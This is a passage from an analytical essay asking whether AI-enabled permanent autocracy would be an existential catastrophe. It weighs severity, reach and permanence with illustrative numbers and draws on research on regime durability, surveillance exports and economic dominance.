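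The first argument that scenario C is a severe loss is that it would be unjust. Nearly everyone would lose any say over the decisions that shape their lives, and on some moral views this is bad in itself, even if the decisions turn out well. On other views, political power matters only because it protects people from tyranny, so they would no longer need it if a benevolent dictator could guarantee them high welfare forever.

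Another loss is variety, which many people value for its own sake. If only a few people's values shape the future, fewer ways of life will survive, although a tolerant regime might preserve many of them.

Perhaps the most serious loss is the chance to correct moral mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Most Romans saw little wrong with keeping slaves, so even a kind emperor who gained permanent control of the world might have made slavery permanent. Present-day rulers presumably have blind spots too, and nobody can list them in advance. As the profile concedes, rulers who cared about getting things right might reflect more than a free society would, but they would be drawing on a narrow range of experience. This argument should worry even people who care only about welfare and do not think injustice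 matters in itself.

How much to subtract for each of these losses is a matter of judgement. The figures below are invented to show how two people who agree on every fact about scenario C could reach different verdicts.

| Loss compared with an expected future of 100 | Voice matters only as protection | Voice matters in itself |
|---|---|---|
| No political voice | 0 | 20 |
| Fewer ways of life | 10 | 20 |
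| Moral errors made permanent | 30 | 30 |
| Value left | 60 | 30 |
| Severity | 40% | 70% |
| Counts at α = 50%? | No | Yes |
| Counts at α = 90%? | No | No |

The two judges disagree only about how much voice and variety are worth, and no new evidence about the regime would settle that. The entry for moral errors, however, is partly a prediction, because it depends on how mistaken the rulers are and whether a free society would have corrected the same mistakes. Someone who expects little moral progress even in a free society should subtract less than 30.

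### No easy eutopia

Both judges compare the regime with the future people can expect. Comparing it with the best future they could have had may give a very different answer. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity survives. He thinks the chance of surviving is probably above 80 per cent, but that a surviving civilisation should expect less than 10 per cent of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

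If those figures are exactly 80 and 10 per cent, guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. This comparison leaves out how hard each gain would be to achieve. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that people may not be able to do much to improve flourishing.

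His low estimate for flourishing comes partly from *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half. They compare reaching a eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and close, or if the crew can navigate well or send out small boats so that not everyone has to find the way. The essay is about the island's size, and they think it is small, meaning that few possible futures are good enough to count as a eutopia.

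MacAskill writes that people who try to picture utopia often describe something like their own society, without its most obvious faults and with plenty of whatever they want. He calls this "common-sense utopia". It may be wonderful compared with the present, but the best feasible futures may improve on it by a far larger margin than it improves on the present. The comfortable regime in scenario C might offer something close to common-sense utopia in everything except politics.

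The essay also considers value as a product of several factors, which helps explain how a pleasant world could fall far short of the best one. Suppose the value of a future depends on five things, such as freedom, wellbeing and the treatment of other species, and a regime achieves 80 per cent of what is possible on each. Averaging the five scores gives 80 per cent, but multiplying them gives only about 33 per cent. Multiplication also means that success in one area cannot make up for near-total failure in another, so a future under a regime that scored 10 per cent on freedom could never be worth more than a tenth of the best future, however rich its people were. This view of value is disputable, since a life with little political freedom still seems to have plenty of other good things in it.

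If very few possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, the expected value of the future is far below the best. For example, an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best gives an expected value of 8 per cent of the best. A permanent regime could therefore be as good as people had reason to expect and still lose 92 per cent of the best feasible value. Under Greaves's definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe.

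A mediocre regime can do harm even when the future would probably have been mediocre anyway, because a small chance of a superb future can supply most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 20 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth 820. The expected value is 18 + 82, or 100. A regime that permanently fixed the future at 20 would be no worse than the most likely outcome, but it would destroy 80 per cent of the expected value by removing the chance of the superb future. If a great future really is hard to achieve, many mediocre regimes will do this kind of damage.

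Concentrated power could also make a near-best future harder to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society might reach one even if only some of its members had the right moral views, because those people could trade and compromise with everyone else. In scenario C, people outside the ruling group would have little to bargain with. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with correct moral views have no obvious advantage in a contest of force, and that without trade and compromise the future would probably have low value. A wise ruler might reach a near-best future without them, but there is no particular reason to expect the winner of a coup to be wise.

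Under MacAskill's categories, a mediocre but permanent world is not an existential catastrophe, because he reserves that term for a near-total loss of value. Such a world is a failure of flourishing, and he still treats preventing it as a priority. He lists reducing the risk that power becomes concentrated in the hands of a few humans as a promising area for work on flourishing. So even if scenario C fails the severity test, it might deserve as much effort as some of the risks that pass.

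### Outcomes worse than extinction

If a regime causes so much suffering that the future is worth −50, the loss is 150 points, one and a half times the loss from painless extinction. The loss is greater because such a regime would prolong the bad in people's lives, which extinction would end along with the good.

A regime with negative value can count as an existential catastrophe even if people have a good chance of overthrowing it. Suppose the future is worth −100 if the regime lasts and 100 if people escape and fully recover, and they have a 70 per cent chance of doing so. The expected loss is 200 × 0.3, or 60 points, which is above the 50 per cent threshold. If the future under a lasting regime were worth 0 instead, the expected loss would be only 30 points.

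A small risk of a terrible ruler can also make a takeover count as an existential catastrophe, even if it would probably turn out well. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and that some might want to cause harm. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the new rulers will provide a comfortable world worth 70, and a 10 per cent chance that they will be cruel enough to make it worth −200. The expected value is 63 − 20, or 43. The takeover therefore counts at the 50 per cent threshold, although its most likely outcome, a world worth 70, would not.

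Whether a regime is worse than extinction depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone unsure which moral theory is right should give suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness. If people under a regime experience five units of happiness for every unit of suffering, the regime is slightly better than extinction at the low end of that range (5 − 4 = 1) and much worse at the high end (5 − 10 = −5).

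People who think extinction would not be bad at all need a different scale, because they cannot measure a loss as a fraction of zero. Some hold this view because humans do so much harm to animals. Greaves suggests that they could use the value of human lives alone as the benchmark, and count a regime as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large part of that value.

The possibility of digital minds, meaning conscious AI systems or simulated people, makes the calculation still more uncertain. Nobody knows whether such minds could exist. In scenario C, AI systems might produce nearly all the wealth. If they can suffer and the rulers treat them as tools, a world that looks pleasant to every human in it could contain an enormous amount of misery. Digital minds might also vastly outnumber humans. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate by Bostrom that the region of space around our galaxy could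 support about 10³⁸ simulated conscious beings per century, compared with perhaps 10¹⁶ human lives in the whole future of an Earth-bound civilisation.

Suppose human lives under the regime contribute 60 points and mistreated digital minds contribute −100. The future is then worth −40, so a regime that would not otherwise have counted as an existential catastrophe is worse than extinction. If there is only an even chance that the systems are conscious, the expected value is 10 (halfway between 60 and −40), a loss of 90 per cent. All of the uncertainty comes from the philosophy of mind rather than politics. But if digital minds were conscious and lived well, they might make the future under the same regime worth more than 100.

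The opposite mistake is to treat systems that feel nothing as if they were people. The civilisation without consciousness that Bostrom describes would be close to a total loss on most theories of wellbeing. According to the EA Forum's entry, someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not consider it a catastrophe at all.

### Whose values decide?

Cremer and Kemp object that these judgements give a small group's ethics too much influence. They say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and combines three beliefs. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of wellbeing. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable for humans to become something more capable than they are now. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should take priority, at least in some situations. Anyone who defines existential catastrophe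 as a loss of value has to use somebody's values, and Cremer and Kemp think the field has mostly used the values in these three beliefs.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey measures what most people want from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp call for much more research on that. They accept that an unpopular view can be right, but they worry that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view is right, particularly for researchers who advise governments.

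Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much technological progress. Under Bostrom's classes, this is permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint, using the example of a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads into space. The author strongly favours ethical views on which a larger happy population is better, but does not think they should be built into the terminology.

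Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and global disasters separately from the ethics of extinction and from questions about which kinds of society are good. They would then let a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking, through public deliberation and surveys.

Greaves's paper contains what amounts to a partial reply. A definition without value judgements would be attractive, but the only one anyone has offered is extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny. Someone could describe the other important cases in neutral language, but would have to use their own values to decide which cases were important. Greaves also doubts that neutral wording would make disagreements easier to resolve. People could agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad existential catastrophes are and disagree about which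 events count. She does not think either is clearly better. Her own definition does not require utilitarianism. She allows that a large enough loss of something other than wellbeing could count, so a person who cares about justice can include its loss.

MacAskill offers another partial answer. He writes that people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", his term for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks viatopia would plausibly have very little existential risk, room for many moral outlooks, many options still open, and careful, reflective ways of making major decisions. This aim lets people criticise a regime for closing off choices without first agreeing on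 what a perfect society is. But it is not neutral, since a religious movement that believes it already knows the right way to live may see no value in keeping other options open.

These replies show that value judgements are unavoidable, but not that the right people are making them, so Cremer and Kemp's criticism still applies to how researchers use the definition in practice. However, their remedy would move scenario C out of the study of risk and into a debate about good and bad societies. This would be odd, because they also warn against giving a tiny minority privileged influence over humanity's fate, and scenario C would give its few rulers that influence and the power to end the debate.

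A reasonable compromise is to estimate severity under several moral views and publish the values behind each estimate. Scenario D is a severe loss whether one cares most about happiness, suffering, freedom or justice, so the choice of moral view hardly affects the verdict. For scenario C, an honest assessor would report both 40 and 70 per cent, and explain that the estimates differ because people disagree about how much a political voice and a variety of ways of life are worth.

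## Judging how much of the future is affected

The reach test concerns a regime's share of the long-run future, not of today's people or land. A country with a tenth of the world's population would control most of the future if it alone settled other planets. A regime that ruled every country on Earth would control much less of the future if people outside its power had already settled the rest of the solar system.

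Suppose a regime never falls and makes its part of the future worth 5 on the 0-to-100 scale, while the rest goes as well as people now expect. If the regime controls a share f of the future, the value left is 5f + 100(1 − f), so the loss is 95f.

| Share of the future | Value left | Loss | Counts at α = 50%? | Counts at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 76 | about 24 | No | No |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5 | No | No |
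| 90% | 14.5 | about 86 | Yes | No |
| 100% | 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes |

A regime this harsh has to control about 53 per cent of the future to count at the lower threshold and about 95 per cent to count at the higher one.

The formula assumes that twice as much of the future is worth twice as much. Some people would say that a single free and flourishing civilisation secures much of what matters, however small it is. If value grew only with the square root of resources, a regime with 90 per cent of them would cause a loss of about 64 points, and one with 25 per cent a loss of about 11. Neither verdict at α = 50 per cent would change.

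### Scenarios A and B

If the mid-sized surveillance state in scenario A has 1 per cent of the world's people and keeps that share of the future, the loss is about one percentage point, even if nobody ever escapes. This is a serious harm, but no reasonable choice of α would make it an existential catastrophe.

Scenario B, in which a small group seizes a superpower, is closer to the thresholds. 80,000 Hours notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of world income. A superpower that kept a quarter of the future would cause a loss of about 24 points, well short of either threshold. The largest powers of the past would also have fallen short. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire at its peak held about 25 per cent of the world's land and people, and communist governments, which were never a single regime, ruled about 33 per cent of the world's people in the mid-1980s.

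A superpower can also do damage outside its borders, through war, threats or its influence over international rules. If the regime in scenario B also made the other three-quarters of the future a fifth worse, the loss would rise from 24 points to about 39.

More importantly, the regime might expand. Let q be the chance that it comes to control 90 per cent of the future rather than 25 per cent. Its expected share is then 0.25 + 0.65q, and the expected loss exceeds 50 points when q is above about 43 per cent. Whether the coup is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens therefore depends largely on how likely a national regime is to become a global one.

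### Why rivals matter twice

Outside rivals limit a regime's reach, because it has no power over what they control. They also make the regime less likely to last. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Even in peacetime, people with a freer and richer neighbour can compare their own rulers with it, and they have somewhere to flee.

Reach and permanence are therefore linked. Suppose a regime with rivals controls a quarter of the future and has a 50 per cent chance of falling. The expected loss is 95 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 12 points. If it eliminates its rivals, so that it controls the whole future and its chance of falling drops to 5 per cent, the expected loss is 95 × 1 × 0.95, or about 90 points. The loss grows almost eightfold when reach grows fourfold, because the regime is also more likely to last.

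Conquest is the most familiar way to eliminate rivals, but a regime might also gain worldwide control without fighting a war.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the economic route. Tom Davidson wrote this tentative analysis for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. AGI might end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend in the same way. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger.

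Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its output. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40 per cent. The leader's share rises to about 86 per cent by the time its output has grown tenfold, and to about 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually makes output infinite, so at best it describes a period before physical limits slow growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

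Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that much together. Davidson thinks the United States might also get there alone, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. This comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because a share of one quarter cannot grow eightfold.

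The main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is the spread of technology. Countries that are behind can copy inventions instead of making them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To stop technology from spreading, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer, stop spies and hackers, and keep foreigners from reverse-engineering the country's products. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with such a concerted effort, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

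He expects this effort to be difficult for the United States partly because its companies compete with one another and many of its citizens would object. These restraints would matter little in scenario B, where a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy could forbid any trade it chose.

A reply in the discussion thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggests that secrets may also become easier to keep, because once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employees are left to leak it or spy on it. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the rest of the world did not attack it or cut off nearly all its trade. If so, even the mid-sized state in scenario A could become a global danger, but only if it led the world in AI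 as well as surveillance.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used simulations to study when an early lead in AGI grows and when it fades. The model has two rival economies, and gaps between them in technology, use of AI and computer hardware can reinforce one another. The leader gets a head start of three months to two years. The two economies converged in 20 to 24 per cent of the simulations. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income after 20 years was at least 100 times the follower's, or at least 99 per cent of their combined income. These percentages varied with the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

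Sytsma's model is better evidence about what dominance depends on than about how likely it is, so these percentages should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges, several of them speculative. One quantity determines whether a lead in AI technology widens by itself. It ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed from the start that the lead would widen. Those simulations produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps.

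Sytsma's results also suggest that rivals would have to act early. Sytsma tested a case in which the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then imposed strong controls on chips, supply chains and infrastructure. This prevented the hundredfold gap in about 12 per cent of cases with self-reinforcing AI progress and 93 per cent of cases without it. Sytsma stresses that even extreme economic dominance need not be permanent and does not by itself let the leader force other countries to obey.

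### Claiming space first

Expanding into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the energy in the solar system would have vastly more than all the others combined. Davidson points out that a leader on Earth will eventually run out of new technologies to discover, and other countries will then catch up. But if the leader has 90 per cent of world output when it expands into space, and claims the same share of resources there, it will keep that share even after other countries match its technology. If the leader is a regime like the one in the table, the loss is about 86 points.

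It is less clear whether a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of the solar system. But if the first country to arrive could keep everyone else out, that country might claim nearly all of it. Davidson leaves open which of these would happen.

How much of the future a regime controls depends partly on how much of the future's value lies beyond Earth. Suppose 10 per cent of that value is on Earth and 90 per cent is elsewhere. A regime that rules a quarter of the Earth but claims 80 per cent of space controls 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 80, or 74.5 per cent, of the future's value. The loss is about 71 percentage points. If nobody ever settles space, the same regime causes a loss of only 24 points. Someone who doubts that people or machines will ever live far from Earth should therefore worry less about this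 route to catastrophe.

The main obstacle to a large claim in space is that other countries have strong reasons to resist it. If they expect the first such claim to leave them powerless, they may make their own claims, demand a share or use force while they still can. The law is a weaker obstacle. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty in space, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it, and calls the current American position very permissive. The essay proposes delaying large-scale extraction, requiring several countries to approve it, or agreeing on limits that would take effect once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy. These proposals might be easier to pass now, while no country is close to gaining from such a claim, but the essay suggests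 that governments do not discuss them seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely.

### Capturing a world government

A totalitarian group that took over a body with authority over the whole world would immediately gain power everywhere. 80,000 Hours compares this to how such groups have taken over democracies from within. Caplan worries that fear of global disasters could lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that would help a later tyrant.

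The best-known argument for giving governments such powers is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and some people are always willing to cause destruction.

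Bostrom thinks that a general ability to protect such a world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. To show how far this could go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI and human monitors use to detect dangerous activity. He concludes that, if the hypothesis is true, people have a reason to favour stronger policing and governance, which they must weigh against dangers including tyranny. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, or recommend building the monitoring system now. He also warns that building a system a future government could easily turn to totalitarian ends is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

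Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a regime that prevents disasters, that today's value of 100 comes from an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 125 and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. A world enforcement body would halve the risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, there is a chance c that a tyrant permanently captures the body and makes the future worth 5. The expected value is 0.9 × [125(1 − c) + 5c], which is above 100 only if c is below about 12 per cent. If c were higher, creating the body would be worse than not creating it, even though it reduced the risk of extinction as its founders intended. If c were only slightly above that level, creating the body would still be at most a risk factor, and the existential catastrophe would occur when the tyrant captured it.

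The main obstacle to this route is the lack of a suitable institution to capture. International bodies enforce their decisions slowly and unevenly, and powerful states are reluctant to give up control.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a world government might arise without anyone agreeing to create one. If the first AGI project quickly developed far more capable systems, and those systems obeyed the project's governing board, the board might be able to decide what happened to everyone else. A private company would be the least likely to gain this power, because its own government could take it over. A government's project would face threats from other countries, which might go to war or withhold chipmaking parts unless they received access to the AI.

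The paper argues that this possibility is a reason to prefer a project run by several democracies, because if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. It also favours an interim agreement that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with such an agreement. A multinational project would be harder to capture, but its capture would be more dangerous because it would have more power than any one country and fewer rivals able to stop it. The paper partly recognises this serious drawback.

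### Several autocracies at once

An existential catastrophe may not require a single world regime. If four unconnected regimes like the one in the table each gained permanent control of 20 per cent of the future, together they would control 80 per cent. The loss would be 76 points, so their combined effect would count as existential at α = 50 per cent.

But Greaves's definition applies to events. If the regimes become permanent one at a time, the expected value falls from 100 to 81, 62, 43 and then 24. The last step is the largest loss as a proportion of the remaining value, at 44 per cent, so no single step is an existential catastrophe, although the four together destroy most of the future's value. It makes more sense to judge the whole process as one event, especially if it has a common cause, such as a technology that makes any autocracy that buys it almost impossible to overthrow.

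People living under an autocracy would also get much less help from a rival autocracy than from a free country. The three superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* limit one another's reach, but none of them offers the others' people a better example or a refuge, and their endless war helps keep all three governments in power.

80,000 Hours says that almost six billion people, roughly 70 per cent of humanity, live in countries without free and fair elections. If all these autocracies became permanent and kept that share of the future, the loss would be about 67 points at a severity of 95 per cent. But many of them are much milder than that, and at an average severity of 50 per cent the loss would be only 35 points.

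### Exports of surveillance technology

Trade in surveillance technology could be the common cause. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

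Autocracies and weak democracies were also especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest. These purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their elections and other institutions. This suggests that governments bought the systems to help them keep power. It does not show that the systems caused the declines, since a government planning a crackdown might have bought them as part of it. Mature democracies import surveillance AI too. Among the 100 largest economies, they averaged about 18 import deals each, while the others averaged between 8 and 9. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that surveillance infrastructure is expanding outside historically authoritarian countries.

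More recent evidence comes from internal files leaked in September 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, list Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia among its foreign customers. They extracted about 6.9 million web domains from the files and tested whether networks in several countries blocked them. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar, but could not test Kazakhstan or Ethiopia. The tests do not show whether Geedge's equipment does the blocking, and they concern censorship rather than facial recognition.

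These governments' fates may be less independent because they share a supplier. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* explains that the company can test new features in China and then send them to foreign customers through software updates. The research group InterSecLab calls the result a "federated system", in which Chinese companies use what they learn from each installation to improve censorship elsewhere. If people in Myanmar discover a way to evade the censors, it might therefore stop working in Ethiopia before anyone there has tried it.

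Suppose that each of the four regimes above has an even chance of lasting forever. The expected loss is 38 points whether or not their fates are linked. But the chance that all four last is 1 in 16 if their fates are independent, and 1 in 2 if either all of them last or none do. The link could also help the regimes' opponents, because a flaw in the shared software would expose every government that used it.

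The evidence so far shows that the tools of repression are spreading, but not that the governments buying them have become permanent or that China controls those governments' futures. A government that buys a censorship system from China still has its own army and interests, and can look for another supplier. For now, the exports are better seen as a risk factor than as an extension of the Chinese regime's reach.

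## How repressive regimes end, and what AI surveillance has changed

No repressive regime has lasted forever, so the permanence test has to start with how long past regimes lasted and what ended them. Evidence about present-day surveillance may then show whether AI has changed a regime's odds of lasting. Both the history and the current evidence matter most for scenario A, in which a mid-sized state watches all of its citizens all of the time, because existing technology is closer to that scenario than to any other.

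### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) traces 280 autocratic regimes in countries with more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive several leaders. It ends when a different group takes over, even if the new group is just as autocratic, as when Iran's clerics replaced the Shah in 1979.

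The median regime lasted 14 years. If a regime has the same chance h of ending every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and a median life of 14 years implies that h is about 4.8 per cent. A direct count gives almost the same rate. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010, so about 226 ended over 4,587 country-years of autocracy, or 4.9 per cent a year. The rate varied widely by type of regime, from about 2 per cent a year for monarchies to about 13 per cent for military regimes.

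The end of a regime often does not free the people living under it, because more than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy. The median unbroken period of autocratic rule, counting successive regimes together, was 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure of democracy. That implies about a 2.5 to 3 per cent chance each year that autocratic rule ends. This is a better baseline for the escape probability than the rate of regime breakdown, because escape requires people to recover their prospects, and a change of rulers alone is not enough. It still overstates the chance of a lasting escape, since a new democracy may also fail.

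| Annual chance of ending | Where the figure comes from | Half are gone after about | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Military regimes | 5 years | 1 in a million |
| 4.8% | All autocratic regimes | 14 years | 0.7% |
| 2.5% | Unbroken autocratic rule | 27 years | 8% |
| 2% | Monarchies | 34 years | 13% |
| 0.07% | Needed for an even chance of 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 93% |
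| 0.00007% | Needed for an even chance of a million years | 1 million years | 99.99% |

A regime with a 2.5 per cent risk of ending each year has about a one in 100 billion chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an annual risk about 36 times lower. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need one about 36,000 times lower. Even then it would not be permanent in the strict sense, because any constant risk makes an end certain eventually. A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its annual risk keeps shrinking towards zero. For example, if the risk started at 2.5 per cent and fell by a fiftieth of its value each year, the regime would have about a 28 per cent chance of never ending.

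Assuming a constant rate probably makes long survival look too unlikely. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, collected data on more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and note that regimes are typically most fragile when they are young. This may partly be a selection effect. Suppose half of all new autocracies have a 10 per cent annual chance of ending and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent, but after 50 years it has fallen to about 1.1 per cent because nearly all the survivors belong to the durable half, even though no individual regime has become stronger.

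Selection also makes it hard to learn much from the longest-lived regimes. If 280 regimes all had the same 4.8 per cent annual chance of ending, about seven of them would last 75 years by luck alone. North Korea's regime may well be unusually durable, and its methods of total control may be the reason, but the Kim dynasty's three-quarters of a century in power does not prove either claim.

The rate also varies widely over time. Djuve and colleagues found that 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down each year between 1880 and the First World War, compared with about 20 per cent in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. The years after each world war were nearly as turbulent, but the period since about 1995 has been calmer. An estimate based only on the past two or three decades would make regimes look more stable than the longer record does, and it is hard to know whether the calm will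 last.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as the end of a regime. Djuve and colleagues count smaller changes of rules than Geddes and colleagues do. Geddes and colleagues treat the Shah's monarchy as one regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide it into three, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, though neither event brought ordinary Iranians nearer to governing themselves. Over the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues find 487 autocratic and democratic periods, so a rate based on the first count would be roughly twice as high.

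The historical record could not show that a regime was permanent even if no autocracy had fallen in those 4,587 country-years. At 95 per cent confidence, such a record would rule out only annual risks of collapse above about 0.065 per cent. A regime facing that risk would have about an even chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. Anyone who claims that a future regime would last a million years therefore has to show that each cause of collapse would no longer operate.

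### What brings them down

*Risks of stable totalitarianism* by 80,000 Hours groups the causes of a repressive regime's end into external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, adds new technologies and ways of organising society that change what people value. These causes often act together, so any count of the regimes ended by each one depends on which cause the researcher considers decisive.

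#### Foreign intervention

Foreign armies ended several of the worst regimes of the twentieth century, but outright conquest has been rare since 1945. Geddes and colleagues list only three autocracies that fell to foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic's in 1965, Afghanistan's in 2001 and Iraq's in 2003. Their list excludes cases in which foreign troops joined a domestic opposition. Wars between states ended many more regimes around the time of Napoleon and in the middle of the twentieth century.

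Outsiders can also change a regime without defeating it. Even a ruler who wants nothing to change may have to respond to technology developed abroad. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. The government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

#### Death and succession

A dictator's death in office usually changes little. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left in any other way. Some of the difference reflects the kind of dictator who dies in office, since one who lasts that long has probably already dealt with his rivals.

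*Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004 that succeeded with attempts that failed. This is a cleaner test of whether the leader matters, because chance often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Successful assassinations of autocrats led to sustained moves towards democracy. A sudden killing gives the inner circle less time to prepare than a long illness does, which may explain why the results differ.

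Some effects of succession also take longer than a year to appear. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A regime can survive its founder and still become a different kind of regime, which could matter as much for the severity test as a collapse.

If death is a weak threat to regimes, ending ageing may not help dictators much. Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, estimated that it would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. *AGI and Lock-in* cited this estimate in 2023 and listed the results as forthcoming, so the estimate deserves less weight than findings whose methods have been published in full. Caplan is far more worried. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia today if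 he had not aged.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because long-ruling dictators such as Stalin tend to lose power differently from the average dictator. Geddes and colleagues give an average of about seven years before somebody removes an autocratic leader, which for most is well before old age becomes a problem. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examined how autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years left power after the Cold War. Death in office was the most common way, at 31 per cent. Among those who were also at least 65 and ruled mainly through personal power, it was 50 per cent.

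Ending ageing would therefore help the leaders who are already hardest to remove, but only to a limited extent. If natural death accounts for half of their exits and the other risks stay the same, abolishing it halves their annual chance of losing power and doubles their expected time left in office. A dictator who could have expected another 10 years might get 20. Ruling for a thousand years would require removing the other risks too.

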